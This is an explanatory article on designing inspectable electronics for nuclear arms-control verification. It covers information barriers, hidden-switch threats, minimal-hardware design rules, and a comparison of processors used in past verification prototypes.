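# Building inspection electronics from few, public and anonymously bought parts

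## What both parties need from an inspection instrument

States that agree to limit their weapons usually want to check on each other, and the check often depends on an instrument such as a radiation detector. States that distrust each other also have to worry about the electronics inside it, because whoever built or last handled them could have arranged a false result. One answer is to build the instrument from few components, publish the whole design, and buy ordinary components so that the seller cannot know what they are for. Researchers in nuclear arms control worked out most of this approach, mainly to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead. Since 2025, some proposals for monitoring AI data centres have borrowed from it.

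### A measurement that nobody may see

On 16 August 2000, Russian officials visited Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico to watch American scientists measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The equipment checked six properties, including the plutonium's isotope ratio, its age and the object's symmetry. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the equipment confirmed that the pit had the declared weapon-grade characteristics without releasing classified information.

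Such a demonstration may not convince inspectors. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Alexander Glaser, a Princeton engineer who works on disarmament, recalls Russian inspectors who travelled to the United States in the early 2000s and saw only a detector's green light. One of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Glaser thought the complaint fair. A party that owns the weapon, builds the detector and controls the room can make the light turn green whenever it wants.

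In these cases the Americans were the host, the party under inspection, and the Russians were the inspector, the party that has to rely on the result. An information barrier sat between the detector and the light. It processes secret measurements and lets out only a simple answer, such as pass or fail. An attribute measurement checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template measurement compares the object's radiation with that of a reference object both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead picked at random from a deployed missile.

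The host must confirm that the instrument is safe to use near a weapon and leaks no secrets, which arms control specialists call certification. The inspector must confirm that it measures accurately and has no hidden functions, which they call authentication. (In computer security, authentication means checking a user's identity, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has typically used the word for checking that data are valid.) These needs conflict because an inspector would like to take the instrument apart after the measurement, when it may still hold secret data and the host least wants anyone to touch it. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a system that met both needs.

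The inspector most fears a hidden switch, a concealed function that changes the result when the instrument receives a secret signal or meets a set condition. Pitts (2009), in *Challenge Measurements for Authentication*, compares the resulting fraud to a shell game. The host presents a fake, the switch produces a pass, and the real item stays in a secret stock. The information barrier makes this easier because an inspector who cannot see the raw data cannot tell that the green light does not follow from them. A hidden switch can be a few lines of software or a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip or circuit made during design, manufacture or delivery.

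So the barrier solves the host's problem but creates a new one for the inspector. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that barriers shift the difficulty from the warhead to the barrier itself. They add that the barrier's integrated circuits are likely to contain millions of elements about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

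### Who supplies the instrument

When the inspected object is secret, the host usually supplies the equipment. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, considered this the most likely arrangement because it protects classified information, which a device built abroad might record and later reveal when it was taken back. They had in mind a store that the US Department of Defense was building at Mayak in Russia for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons. Russia was to build the measuring equipment, and American inspectors were to rely on it. Within about a year of the Los Alamos demonstration, American laboratories were working out how to trust Russian electronics behind a Russian information barrier.

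The problem remains if the inspector brings the instrument, because the host still has to certify it, which can involve extensive access. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, with the inspector present, and kept it in one of the host's own buildings between uses. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call certification a prime opportunity for tampering in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, and they assume that a determined state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace.

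A commercial product still counts as supplied by one of the parties, even though neither government made it. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Jay Brotz of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defines the supplier as whichever party last had sole control of the equipment. If the host buys a detector from a catalogue and has it waiting when the inspectors arrive, the detector counts as host-supplied. The manufacturer's reputation is evidence about the detector as it left the factory, but the host has since had time alone with it. Likewise, an instrument that the inspector last held alone is inspector-supplied, and the host then has the harder job of certifying it.

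In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) propose a mixed arrangement in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector provides the program that runs on it.

### Why testing with known samples is not enough

The obvious check is functional testing, which means putting a known object in front of the detector and seeing whether the right light comes on. Vavrek and colleagues write that authentication under New START consisted mainly of such tests, with inspectors confirming that neutron detectors gave higher counts near a calibration source and doing little or nothing to look for tampering in the counter's software. That may have been tolerable for a simple device used mainly to confirm that no nuclear material was present. A functional test finds an instrument that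 is badly designed, wrongly assembled or broken, but it misses a hidden switch because the host leaves the switch off during the test.

The inspector could feed the instrument random inputs and watch for a wrong answer, hoping to set off the switch by chance. A narrower trigger makes this less likely to work. If each random trial has a probability *p* of meeting the switch's condition, the probability of meeting it at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

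Suppose a secret 32-bit signal, a string of 32 ones and zeros, triggers the switch. Only one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible strings works, so a million random trials have about a 0.02% chance of finding the switch. After each trial, the inspector must take a measurement to see whether the result has changed. At 30 seconds per measurement, a million trials take nearly a year, and an even chance of success takes about three billion trials, or some 2,800 years. A host could make the search far longer by using 64 bits, at almost no extra cost.

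Even this calculation is too favorable to the inspector, because it assumes that the inspector already knows where the signal enters. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) list some possible routes in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL): a radio signal, the time between two button presses, the value of a bar code and the weight of the canister under inspection.

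Random testing works against a wide trigger, as Vavrek and colleagues have shown on real equipment. In their scenario, the host removes 10% of the radioactive material from a weapon and hides code in the instrument that duplicates 10% of the recorded gamma rays, but only between two and three o'clock on the afternoon of the inspection. Before handing over the instrument, the inspector makes 100 measurements of a caesium source, each with randomly chosen settings, including the time on the instrument's clock. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the same sequence and compares the two sets of spectra. The clock settings ranged from one o'clock to four, so about a third fell inside the window. In the test, 38 of the 100 comparisons crossed the alarm threshold, while an untampered system raised no alarms. With *p* near one third, the chance that all 100 trials would miss the window is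 practically zero.

The same researchers describe a switch that their test would miss. Code that activates only when it detects the gamma spectrum of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium would stay inactive through any number of caesium measurements. Testing with uranium and plutonium sources might activate it, though such sources are harder to work with in the field. The method is also less useful for the instruments where it is most needed, because an information barrier typically reduces their measurements to between one and six bits of output, which leaves little to compare.

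Authentication therefore has to cover what is inside the instrument. Brotz describes the task for both parties as making sure that the equipment has the agreed functions and no additional ones. Ruling out additional functions is the hard part, because watching the instrument work correctly can't show that it has none, so somebody has to account for every part that could contain one.

### Three precautions and where they came from

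The method described at the start consists of three precautions, each against a different way of cheating.

An instrument with few parts has fewer places to hide something. When a circuit has only a few hundred visible components, an inspector can look at each one, test it, and ask why it is there. For this reason, Kowitt and colleagues built the signal path of their warhead instrument from about 500 common discrete parts, such as resistors and single transistors.

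Publishing the design stops a builder from passing off an undeclared function as a normal part of the instrument. It also gives inspectors a reference to compare the built instrument against, and lets people outside both governments look for mistakes or traps in the design.

Buying ordinary parts anonymously protects against the supplier and against a government that might pressure the supplier. A supplier that does not know which of its many customers is building a treaty instrument cannot easily prepare a special component for it. This protection ends at delivery, after which the rule of last sole control applies. Kowitt and colleagues chose very common transistors but concede that somebody could still substitute a malicious component during fabrication or shipping. They leave rules on the origin of parts to later work and to treaty negotiators.

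All three ideas appear, at least in outline, in papers that US laboratories wrote around 2001. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) trace this work to two expert groups funded by the Departments of Energy and Defense: the Information Barrier Working Group, which began meeting in January 1999, and the Authentication Task Force of September 2000. The resulting papers mainly proposed design for authentication, in which engineers must plan for the inspector's examination before they choose any parts. Kouzes and Fuller warned that design and purchasing decisions can determine whether later authentication is possible.

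Geelhood and colleagues, writing with the Mayak store in view, set four aims for such a design:

- The builders assemble the instrument as designed.
- It works as designed under all environmental and radiation conditions.
- Its architecture is transparent enough for the inspector to follow the data through every step of processing.
- It contains no hidden feature that would pass material inconsistent with the host's declaration.

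They also argued that if the inspector cannot establish that an instrument is credible, it would be far more cost-effective simply to trust the host's declaration about what is in the canister. An inspector who uses such an instrument still has to take the host's word, now about a complicated machine, and pays for the machine as well. Similarly, software without source code may be a little cheaper to buy, but the authentication team then has to reconstruct the source code at huge cost, out of the same limited budget.

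The argument is hard to answer when nobody has authenticated the instrument. It is weaker when the instrument is partly authenticated, as in most real cases. A host that wants to cheat must then rig a machine that the inspector will partly examine, which carries a risk that a bare declaration does not. Kouzes and Fuller describe five assurance levels, from unauthenticated to the highest level that is economically possible. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, point out that confidence can approach 100% but never reach it, however much the parties spend.

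The early papers treated the three precautions unevenly. They stated outright that hardware should be simple and have no extraneous functions. They understood openness as complete documentation for the two governments. White (2001), in *Increasing Inspectability of Hardware and Software for Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes*, described a "perfect" system, only as complex as its task requires, whose hardware, software and design tools are all available to both countries in source form. White thought such a system was probably unattainable but still useful as a direction. Publishing the design to the whole world goes further than most of these papers proposed.

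Anonymous purchase was the least developed of the three. Kouzes and Fuller suggested an "anonymous buy" of commercial software, which Kouzes and colleagues called a blind buy, so that the inspector could compare an independent copy with the one in the instrument. Geelhood and colleagues held that an inspector could accept a standard mass-market processor without seeing its internal code if the designer could not readily alter that code without destroying the chip, and if the inspector could independently buy another one to compare. A natural next step was to extend anonymous purchase from software to the components themselves.

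Kouzes and Fuller openly accepted that an instrument built this way would perform worse than one built for speed or precision. For example, they preferred an older processor to a newer, more powerful one because it has fewer features that the measurement does not need.

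## Cutting the circuit down to what the measurement needs

A hidden switch needs a way to receive its signal, a place to store its instructions or the false data it will substitute, and a way to change the output. Completely removing any one of these would disable the switch, but designers can seldom do that, so they restrict all three and lay out what remains so that an inspector can see it. Geelhood and colleagues wrote rules for this in their guidelines for the Mayak instruments, and most of the rules involve leaving something out.

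Every function left in the instrument adds to the inspector's work, even if the measurement never uses it. Karpius and Williams (about 2009), in *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, a design study from Los Alamos, write that examiners have to take a circuit apart one component at a time, so the work rises in proportion to the number of components. Kouzes and colleagues add that the work also depends on how the parts interact, and the number of interactions can grow faster than the number of parts. Going from ten to twenty modules that can all exchange signals raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

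A small circuit is also easier to test. A circuit with *n* bits of memory can be in up to 2^*n* states. Ten bits allow 1,024 states, which a test rig can step through in moments, while one kilobyte allows a number of states that is 2,467 digits long. Karpius and Williams therefore want the inspector to be able to reach every state of the instrument through its normal inputs. Testing every state covers only the circuit in the drawings, so the inspector still has to check that nothing else is on the board.

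### Closing the ways in

The American instruments of 2000 ran on small, stackable PC/104 computer boards. These boards generally had connectors for floppy and hard disks, which stay empty in an instrument with an information barrier. A concealed component could use their idle wires to send a trigger signal to the processor. Geelhood and colleagues want the builder to fix every unused input at a constant voltage, preferably by grounding it, so that no other component can take over the line. A plug that sets all the unused pins at once is a neater way to do this.

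A signal on an interrupt line makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a different piece of code, so an unused interrupt line would make a good hidden switch. The program should ignore unused interrupt lines, and the wiring should also hold them in a state that cannot cause an interrupt. Spare features in bought equipment can provide other routes for hidden signals. Some backup power supplies exchange data with the computer they serve, so Geelhood and colleagues prefer a "dumb" one that only supplies power.

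Radio signals can reach the electronics without a connector. Both parties want a metal enclosure because it keeps these signals out and stops the electronics from broadcasting secrets. Kouzes and Fuller therefore describe the information barrier as two-way. Geelhood and colleagues would also test the detectors by aiming a radar gun or another transmitter at them over a wide range of frequencies. The helium-filled tubes that count neutrons have a history of responding to radio and radar, so a transmitter might add false counts even if the equipment contains no hidden receiver.

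The operator still has to start the measurement, usually by pressing a button. If the program reads the button directly and uses a 1 MHz clock, which ticks once per microsecond, it could in principle distinguish about 900,000 press durations between 0.1 and 1 second. A single press could then carry log₂(900,000) ≈ 19.8 bits. A finger isn't that precise, but a concealed device that worked the button could be. An operator who can time a press to the nearest tenth of a second has ten durations to choose from, and six presses give a million combinations.

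Geelhood and colleagues would put a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, between the button and the computer. Pressing the button sets the flip-flop to 1, and it stays there until the computer reads it and resets it to 0. The computer therefore receives one event, however long the press lasts. The contacts have to switch cleanly, because a contact that bounces on release could set the flip-flop again and reveal how long the press lasted. Alternatively, they would use a monostable circuit, which responds to a press with a fairly long pulse of fixed duration.

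The computer can still measure the interval between two presses, because it has to receive each press when it happens. Geelhood and colleagues leave this to the written procedure, which should fix the order of the presses and the time between them. If the inspector calls out when to make each press, the host's operator can use reaction time to shift it by little more than a fraction of a second.

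Nobody can close the detector's input, so grounded pins and flip-flops don't protect against a switch triggered by the inspected material itself. Against such a switch, the inspector has to rely on limiting what the electronics behind the detector can store and change.

### Leaving no room for spare data

A gamma-ray spectrum is a table of how many gamma rays the detector recorded at each energy. With 4,096 energy channels and two bytes per channel, it takes up eight kilobytes. An instrument with that much spare memory could store the spectrum of a genuine item and substitute it when the host presents a fake.

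Geelhood and colleagues therefore want memory chips no larger than the program and its data require. If the only available chip is too large, the builder can disable some of its address lines, the wires the processor uses to select a memory location. Fixing the top address line at one value makes half the chip inaccessible. Any remaining unused bytes should hold a value that cannot be changed without erasing a whole block, so nobody can quietly add data one byte at a time.

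The program should be stored in a write-once chip and run directly from it. If the processor first copied the program into rewritable memory, other code could alter the copy. Some memory chips and microprocessors accept new contents only when one pin receives a voltage well above the normal operating level. The board should make it impossible to supply that voltage, and an inspector should be able to see this easily.

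These rules protect better against stored spectra than against stored instructions. Code that turns a fail into a pass may need only a few bytes, which could fit among the legitimate instructions. The inspector must therefore also compare the memory's complete contents with a golden copy, the reference version both parties have agreed on.

### Keeping the signal path open to inspection

A switch can act anywhere between the detector and the light. Pulses from a gamma-ray detector first pass through an amplifier and a discriminator, which ignores pulses below a set height. A multichannel analyser then sorts the remaining pulses by height to build the spectrum. The analyser is the first part of the instrument to hold the whole spectrum, so it could change selected channels or replace all of them.

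Geelhood and colleagues were wary of commercial analysers for this reason. Many contained their own processors, and one well-known model, the Canberra Inspector, apparently used an undocumented microprocessor to control its settings. They recommended either using an analyser built entirely from fixed circuits or omitting the analyser and having the main computer build the spectrum. An analyser with several memory buffers should clear them all before each measurement, so that it cannot return an old spectrum as a new one. Clearing them again afterwards helps the host by reducing the time that secret data stay in the instrument.

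They preferred separate analogue components for the amplifier and discriminator to mixed-signal chips, which combine analogue and digital circuits in one package. The inspector can probe the wire between a separate amplifier and discriminator to check that the pulses have the right shape and the threshold is realistic, but in a mixed-signal chip that connection may be inside the package.

They also wanted to use only one computer wherever one could do the work. White observed that computers were the most complex and least inspectable parts of the systems demonstrated by 2001. Each extra computer adds its own startup software and another link over which data can change. If the design needs several, they should be the same model and revision from the same vendor, so that the inspector has only one type to study.

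The output should be equally simple. A pass light and a fail light can show very little, while a screen that displays text could leak secret numbers to the inspector. A screen supplied by the host could also deceive the inspector by showing convincing results from a prepared script during tests with unclassified sources. Geelhood and colleagues accept a screen for such tests if the parties disconnect it before the secret measurement and the inspector authenticates it separately.

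### Boards that a camera can record

During a joint inspection, the inspector may have little time and may not be allowed to touch the circuit with a probe. Geelhood and colleagues therefore want boards that the inspector can check from photographs of both sides.

Printed circuit boards with two layers of conductors, one on each face, are easier to inspect than boards with three or more, which have buried conductors that a camera cannot see. Two layers require a larger board, but size was not a constraint for the Mayak equipment. Hand-wired boards are harder to inspect because the inspector would have to trace each wire with an electrical measurement. Ball-grid packages are also unsuitable because their contacts sit underneath the chip, where they are hidden once the board is assembled.

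Other rules keep the photographs comparable with the drawings:

- Chips keep their original manufacturer's name and part number, which some equipment makers remove or change.
- Boards have no jumpers or switches, or as few as possible, since each one is a setting that somebody could change between inspections.
- If the design needs a correction, the builder makes a new board instead of adding wires to the old one.

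Photographs can show that a chip has the right label and connections, but the circuit inside could still differ from the one named on the label.

### What a stripped-down instrument gives up

The preference for ordinary parts does not extend to finished commercial products, because manufacturers add features to suit many customers and the inspector has to rule out a hidden function in each feature. The builders of a later American instrument, NG-AMS, used commercial equipment wherever they could. According to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, this made construction easier but authentication harder.

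Karpius and Williams took the opposite approach and sketched an instrument with everything except the detectors and their preamplifiers on a single custom board. For neutron counting, the instrument collects the data without software. A chain of flip-flops stores the incoming pulses for a set time so that the circuit can count how many neutrons arrive close together, which helps to determine the mass of plutonium. This circuit needs only ordinary 7400-series logic chips, each containing a few simple circuits.

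For gamma rays they started from an analyser that Los Alamos had developed in the early 1990s and removed whatever their measurement did not need. The original could work with different detectors and a choice of settings. Their version would have fixed settings and 512 channels, covering mainly the energies from about 630 to 670 keV. That range is enough to find the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which indicates whether the material is suitable for weapons:

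*N*₂₄₀ / *N*₂₃₉ = (*I*₆₄₂ / *I*₆₄₆) × (*T*₂₄₀ / *T*₂₃₉) × (*B*₆₄₆ / *B*₆₄₂) × (*E*₆₄₆ / *E*₆₄₂)

Here *N* is the amount of each isotope, *I* the number of counts in its gamma-ray peak at 642 or 646 keV, *T* its half-life, *B* the fraction of decays that emit that gamma ray, and *E* the detector's relative efficiency at that energy. The two energies are so close that the efficiencies are practically equal, so the last factor drops out. Half-lives and decay fractions are known constants, so the instrument only has to measure the two peaks. It adds up the counts in fixed regions of the spectrum and subtracts the background and any overlapping peaks, without fitting a curve.

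In a test on four sets of plutonium data, this short program gave results comparable with those of FRAM, an established and much more elaborate analysis program. The results are encouraging, but four spectra cannot show how well the method works with unusual material or interference. The instrument would also be useless for most other jobs, because measuring a different material would require changing the hardware.

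Karpius and Williams also found limits to simplification. An analyser with too simple an amplifier blurs the peaks, and the two they need are only 4 keV apart. They tried to avoid floating-point arithmetic, the processor's way of handling fractions, by calculating in advance which neutron counts would be acceptable. But the equations were nonlinear, and reversing them made them no simpler. They accepted a processor with floating-point hardware because doing without it would have required more software.

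### Faults in the American system of 2000

The stated objectives of the instrument that Russian officials saw at Los Alamos in August 2000 were to protect classified information and to convince the officials that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a system. Geelhood and colleagues, who criticized the instrument, worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belonged to the project team and knew the equipment well. They reported no hidden switch, but they identified parts in which an inspector could not have ruled one out.

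The most serious problem was an input/output card in the main computer. All its signals, from four serial ports and six digital ports, passed through an FPGA, a chip whose logic circuit is set by a configuration file. The FPGA loaded this file from a memory chip in a socket each time the power came on. The inspector had no way to examine the intended configuration or confirm that the FPGA was running it. Anyone who could replace the memory chip could change the circuit without altering any visible connection.

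This weakness undermined the data barrier, a set of simple circuits between the computer and the display. The barrier held the results in flip-flops, which were supposed to make the output less vulnerable to software changes. But the input/output card and the computer's program controlled what reached the flip-flops, and Geelhood and colleagues concluded that either could easily subvert them. The inspector therefore had to examine extra hardware that provided little protection.

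They found other parts the instrument didn't need. A separate video card was unnecessary because serial ports already on the processor boards could have driven the temporary display screens. The instrument sent its results as light to a stand-alone display, which turned them back into electrical signals, but lights on the main cabinet would have been enough. They also wanted to use fewer serial ports by connecting fewer computers, ideally just one.

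The pass and fail lights used more wires than necessary. The design had separate pass and fail signals for each attribute. One signal could have shown both results, with a shared second signal to turn the lights on only when the measurement was complete. For six attributes, that would reduce twelve lines to seven. However, in the original design neither light comes on if a wire breaks, whereas a single line with a broken wire may still show a result.

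In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) offer an explanation for such faults. They class the system as host-driven, meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment before the inspector has an often very limited chance to authenticate it. *Advances in Information Barrier Design*, another Los Alamos paper, likewise describes the early demonstrations as focused largely on security.

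The Trusted Radiation Identification System, another American instrument of the period, had comparable problems. Weber, Strother and colleagues report in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the instrument's multichannel analyser sat outside the protected enclosure, and that a programmable logic chip inside held data that the software checks did not cover.

### When the host's safeguards add parts

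MacArthur and colleagues list fourteen design principles, including simplicity, minimal functionality and complete documentation, and find that ten matter to both the host and the inspector. Only the host needs the instrument to fail without releasing secrets and to hold no secrets when switched off. Tamper indication and protection against unauthorized access matter mainly to the inspector, because the instrument is already in the host's building.

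Designers who agree that the instrument should be simple can still disagree about how many safeguards it needs. *Information Barriers* (MacArthur, 2000) recommends several moderately strong layers of protection instead of one very strong layer, so that no single failure exposes classified information. Each layer should be simple enough to inspect, but every electronic layer adds parts. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) lists custom hardware and constrained processing among the typical drawbacks of such barriers.

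The 2000 system had a security watchdog, a circuit that shut the instrument down if somebody opened it during a secret measurement. A watchdog has to detect when the doors are open, and a hidden switch could use that information to stay off whenever an inspector was looking inside. Geelhood and colleagues accept a watchdog if the computer that analyses the data has no access to its signals. The designers of the 2000 system had connected the watchdog to that computer only through the power supply. Similarly, the open mode that MacArthur considers necessary for inspection helps the inspector only if the measuring electronics cannot detect which mode they are in.

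A variable aperture, a motorized shutter in front of the gamma-ray detector, is harder to justify. It limits the radiation that reaches the detector so that nobody can infer secrets from the count rate, but it also changes the detector's efficiency as it moves. The software then has to correct for the shutter's position, and an accidental or deliberate error in that correction could falsify the plutonium mass if the instrument derives it from gamma rays. The aperture also requires an extra input or output on the computer. Geelhood and colleagues thought that a store of identical containers with known loading might not need the aperture, and that leaving it out would greatly simplify the system.

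The right number of computers is less clear. White describes an American system with two Pentium-class computers and a controlled interface between them to manage sensitive information. In the 2024 design by Brotz and colleagues, one side of the instrument processes the secret data, and each party supplies its own separate electronics for reading the result. Karpius and Williams instead saved parts by moving the data barrier's functions into their single processor. That leaves the inspector less to examine, but one faulty or malicious program could then both mishandle the secret data and control what leaves the instrument. A host that follows MacArthur's advice about single failures would have good reason to refuse the single-processor design.

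Counting parts can also mislead when a designer must choose between using a spare feature and adding a component. The unused disk connectors on a PC/104 board could drive the pass and fail lights, which would avoid an extra card. But the program would have to control the lines directly, which their designers did not intend, and the inspector would have to understand the disk interface to check it. A plain output card adds hardware but may take less time to examine. Geelhood and colleagues called the choice subjective.

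## Choosing a processor

A circuit board that meets every rule for inspectable wiring can still carry a chip with millions of transistors that nobody outside its manufacturer has examined. Before choosing a chip, the designer has to decide how much computing the measurement needs.

### From fixed circuits to complete computers

Some tasks need no processor. The data barrier that Los Alamos engineers proposed in *Advances in Information Barrier Design* has none, and an electrical engineer can check its schematic quickly. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) propose producing even the gamma-ray spectrum without a processor. Their planned module would sort analogue pulses into a few energy bins, and switches or dials on the board would set the boundaries. They still had to find out how few bins would be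 enough. Fixed circuits become unwieldy when the instrument must also calibrate itself and compare two spectra, so most designs include a processor.

The smallest common choice is an 8-bit microcontroller. This single chip combines a processor, memory, and input and output circuits, and it handles numbers eight bits at a time. The Los Alamos engineers recommended the Intel 8051 for the last computing stage before the display. So many people have worked with this chip that an inspector could easily find an expert on it.

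Old desktop processors such as the Intel 80386 are more powerful but need other chips to manage memory, interrupts, and input and output. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a design study by a Russian weapons laboratory and Sandia, preferred other kinds of chip because this arrangement was largely redundant and less transparent. The most powerful option is a modern single-board computer, which has hundreds of megabytes of memory and usually runs Linux.

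### The processors in eight information barriers

Kütt and Glaser compared the data-processing electronics of eight information barriers, including two of their own. ROM-DOS, which appears several times in the comparison, is a version of MS-DOS for embedded computers.

| Instrument | Origin | Processor | Clock | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven, from the late 1980s | Intel 186 and an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
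| AMS/IB | US laboratories, shown in 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, some Windows |
| NG-AMS | US laboratories, 2005–2008 | x86 for data acquisition, 8051 for the barrier | Not given for x86, 12 MHz for 8051 | Windows XP, custom |
| TRIS | Sandia, 1999–2001 | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| NG-TRIS | Sandia, by 2010 | AMD 586 and an FPGA | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UKNI | Britain and Norway, from 2007 | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
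| IBX | Princeton, 2015 | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton, by 2017 | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

Most of these projects aimed for simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser concluded that few achieved it. The instruments also did not become steadily simpler over time. In NG-AMS, a single 8-bit microcontroller replaced the 80386 computer that had combined the results. But according to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, the computer that supplied the microcontroller's data ran Windows XP from a CD-ROM image of about 400 megabytes. Each computer in the 2000 instrument had started from an image the size of a floppy disk. A script operated the NG-AMS analysis programs by imitating a keyboard and mouse. An inspector could therefore account for every instruction in the microcontroller and still know little about where its data came from.

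The visible parts of the first Princeton instrument, IBX, were a commercial board called the Red Pitaya and a high-voltage supply for the detector. The board held a two-core processor, an FPGA and 256 megabytes of memory, so IBX was probably among the most complex of the eight instruments by number of transistors, although it was among the simplest by number of components. Its software was public, but the processor, the FPGA's configuration file and the board's circuit were proprietary.

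The British–Norwegian instrument came closer to the goal, with an 8-bit microcontroller, custom software and published schematics. Kütt and Glaser pointed out in a 2017 conference talk, *Vintage Verification*, that the microcontroller's internal design was closed and that its built-in flash memory could leak data. A second microcontroller, which timed the analogue circuit, also needed checking.

Inspectors have not used any of these instruments under a treaty. As of 2020, the only radiation detector they had used under a nuclear weapons limitation treaty was a simple neutron counter, according to Polack and colleagues. The case for one processor over another is therefore based on prototypes and argument.

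### White's rule and its conditions

White gave the basic rule in 2001 that, all else being equal, an Intel 80386 is preferable to a Pentium 4, and MS-DOS to Windows NT. AMD's version of the 386 had about 200,000 transistors, against 100 million in its 2003 Opteron, according to the National Academies' *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005). Many of the added transistors served to run demanding programs faster, which is of little use to an instrument that does one modest calculation.

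The simpler processor also has to be adequate for the measurement. Kryukov and colleagues wanted at least 100 million floating-point operations per second to process their spectra. The 6502 has no floating-point hardware and no multiply instruction. If the parties insist on a detailed spectrum and an elaborate analysis, they may rule out the simplest chips.

A smaller operating system can also be less open. White reported that the source code of ROM-DOS cost about $10,000 per party, and that rebuilding the system from it required five closed-source development tools. White recommended eCos, an open-source system that developers can shrink to four kilobytes by removing unneeded functions. Russian engineers later used eCos in AVNG, an instrument they demonstrated at Sarov in 2009.

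Designers can also divide the work among several simple processors. Landry, Gratton and MacArthur (2002), in *Multiple Processors vs. A Single Processor In Attribute Measurement Systems*, preferred this to one processor that switches between tasks. Each processor can have just enough memory for its own task, and identical boards provide a larger pool for random selection, which makes a rigged board less likely to end up in the position where the rigging would work.

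Geelhood and colleagues had preferred a single computer. Landry and colleagues accept that the links between processors need protection, and that a failure is about three times as likely with three equally reliable processors as with one. They compared generic designs and did not measure how long each would take to inspect, so their paper does not settle the disagreement.

### Microcode

A program consists of instructions such as "add these two numbers". In many processors, each instruction sets off a series of smaller steps, such as connecting a register (a small store inside the processor) to the adder and saving the sum. Microcode is the list of these steps, stored inside the chip, one level below the program that the inspector reads.

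Suppose somebody changes the microcode for the instruction that compares two numbers, so that it reports a match whenever a certain value is in a register. The instrument's program would still be identical to the golden copy, but the instrument could pass a fake. Kryukov and colleagues think that complete documentation will expose any switch in the software, because an inspector can follow it down to single processor instructions. They do not have this confidence in the hardware, because the available documents do not show the silicon, and an inspector could not check it quickly even if they did. In the worst case they imagine a "shadow processor", built from undocumented functions, that monitors the legitimate program and changes its results.

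The Register (2010) reported on defences against hidden instructions that insiders might add while a design team writes the microcode. In tests on a simplified version of Sun's OpenSPARC T2 processor, the defences flagged all the attacks of two main types. The researchers assumed that the insiders work in one part of the team. They accepted that a well-funded state could buy out the whole team but thought this less likely, although such a state is the opponent an arms inspector expects.

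Microcode can also change after the chip leaves the factory. Intel's desktop processors since the mid-1990s, including the Pentium 4, accept microcode updates that the computer loads each time it starts. Geelhood and colleagues require that nobody can readily alter unseen internal code. These processors fail that test, while an older one with permanent microcode may pass. The 6502 has no separate microcode store. Fixed circuits on the chip decode its instructions, and these circuits are visible in a photograph of the silicon.

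### How well people know the 6502

MOS Technology developed the 6502 in the 1970s, and manufacturers used it in home computers, game consoles and arcade machines. According to Kütt and Glaser, it has 4,237 transistors, 1,019 of which act only as resistors. The chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres. Its 8-micrometre technology is about 600 times coarser than a 14-nanometre process, so the circuit is visible under an ordinary optical microscope.

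Enthusiasts have used this to reconstruct the design without the original drawings. The Visual 6502 team dissolved a chip in acid, photographed the silicon, traced every transistor and built a simulator that runs 6502 programs. *The MOnSter 6502* describes a working replica made from individual transistors and resistors on a large circuit board. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood at the transistor level. By comparison, Intel's x86 manuals have more pages than the 6502 has transistors (*Intel x86 documentation has more pages than the 6502 has transistors*, 2013).

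Transistor counts differ even for this circuit. The Visual 6502 team counted 3,510 switching transistors, or 4,528 including those that act as resistors. The builders of the replica used 3,218 switching transistors and 1,019 that act as resistors, which gives the total of 4,237 that Kütt and Glaser cite. The parties would have to explain the difference of 292 switching transistors before using either version as a golden copy.

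A circuit diagram also leaves out some electrical behaviour. The 6502 subtracts one from an 8-bit number by adding 255, which it produces by briefly charging eight wires. In the replica, two of the wires lost their charge too soon and the circuit read 238. According to *A MOnSter Mystery, Solved*, the builder corrected this by adding small capacitors. The diagram was right, but it did not show how long the wires had to hold their charge. A malicious change to such a property might not appear in a diagram traced from photographs.

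### What simplicity protects against

The main benefit of a small chip is that additions are easier to notice. A hidden switch made of 100 transistors would add about 2.4% to the transistor count of a 6502. The same switch would add 0.0025% to the AMD 586 used in TRIS-type instruments, which has about four million transistors.

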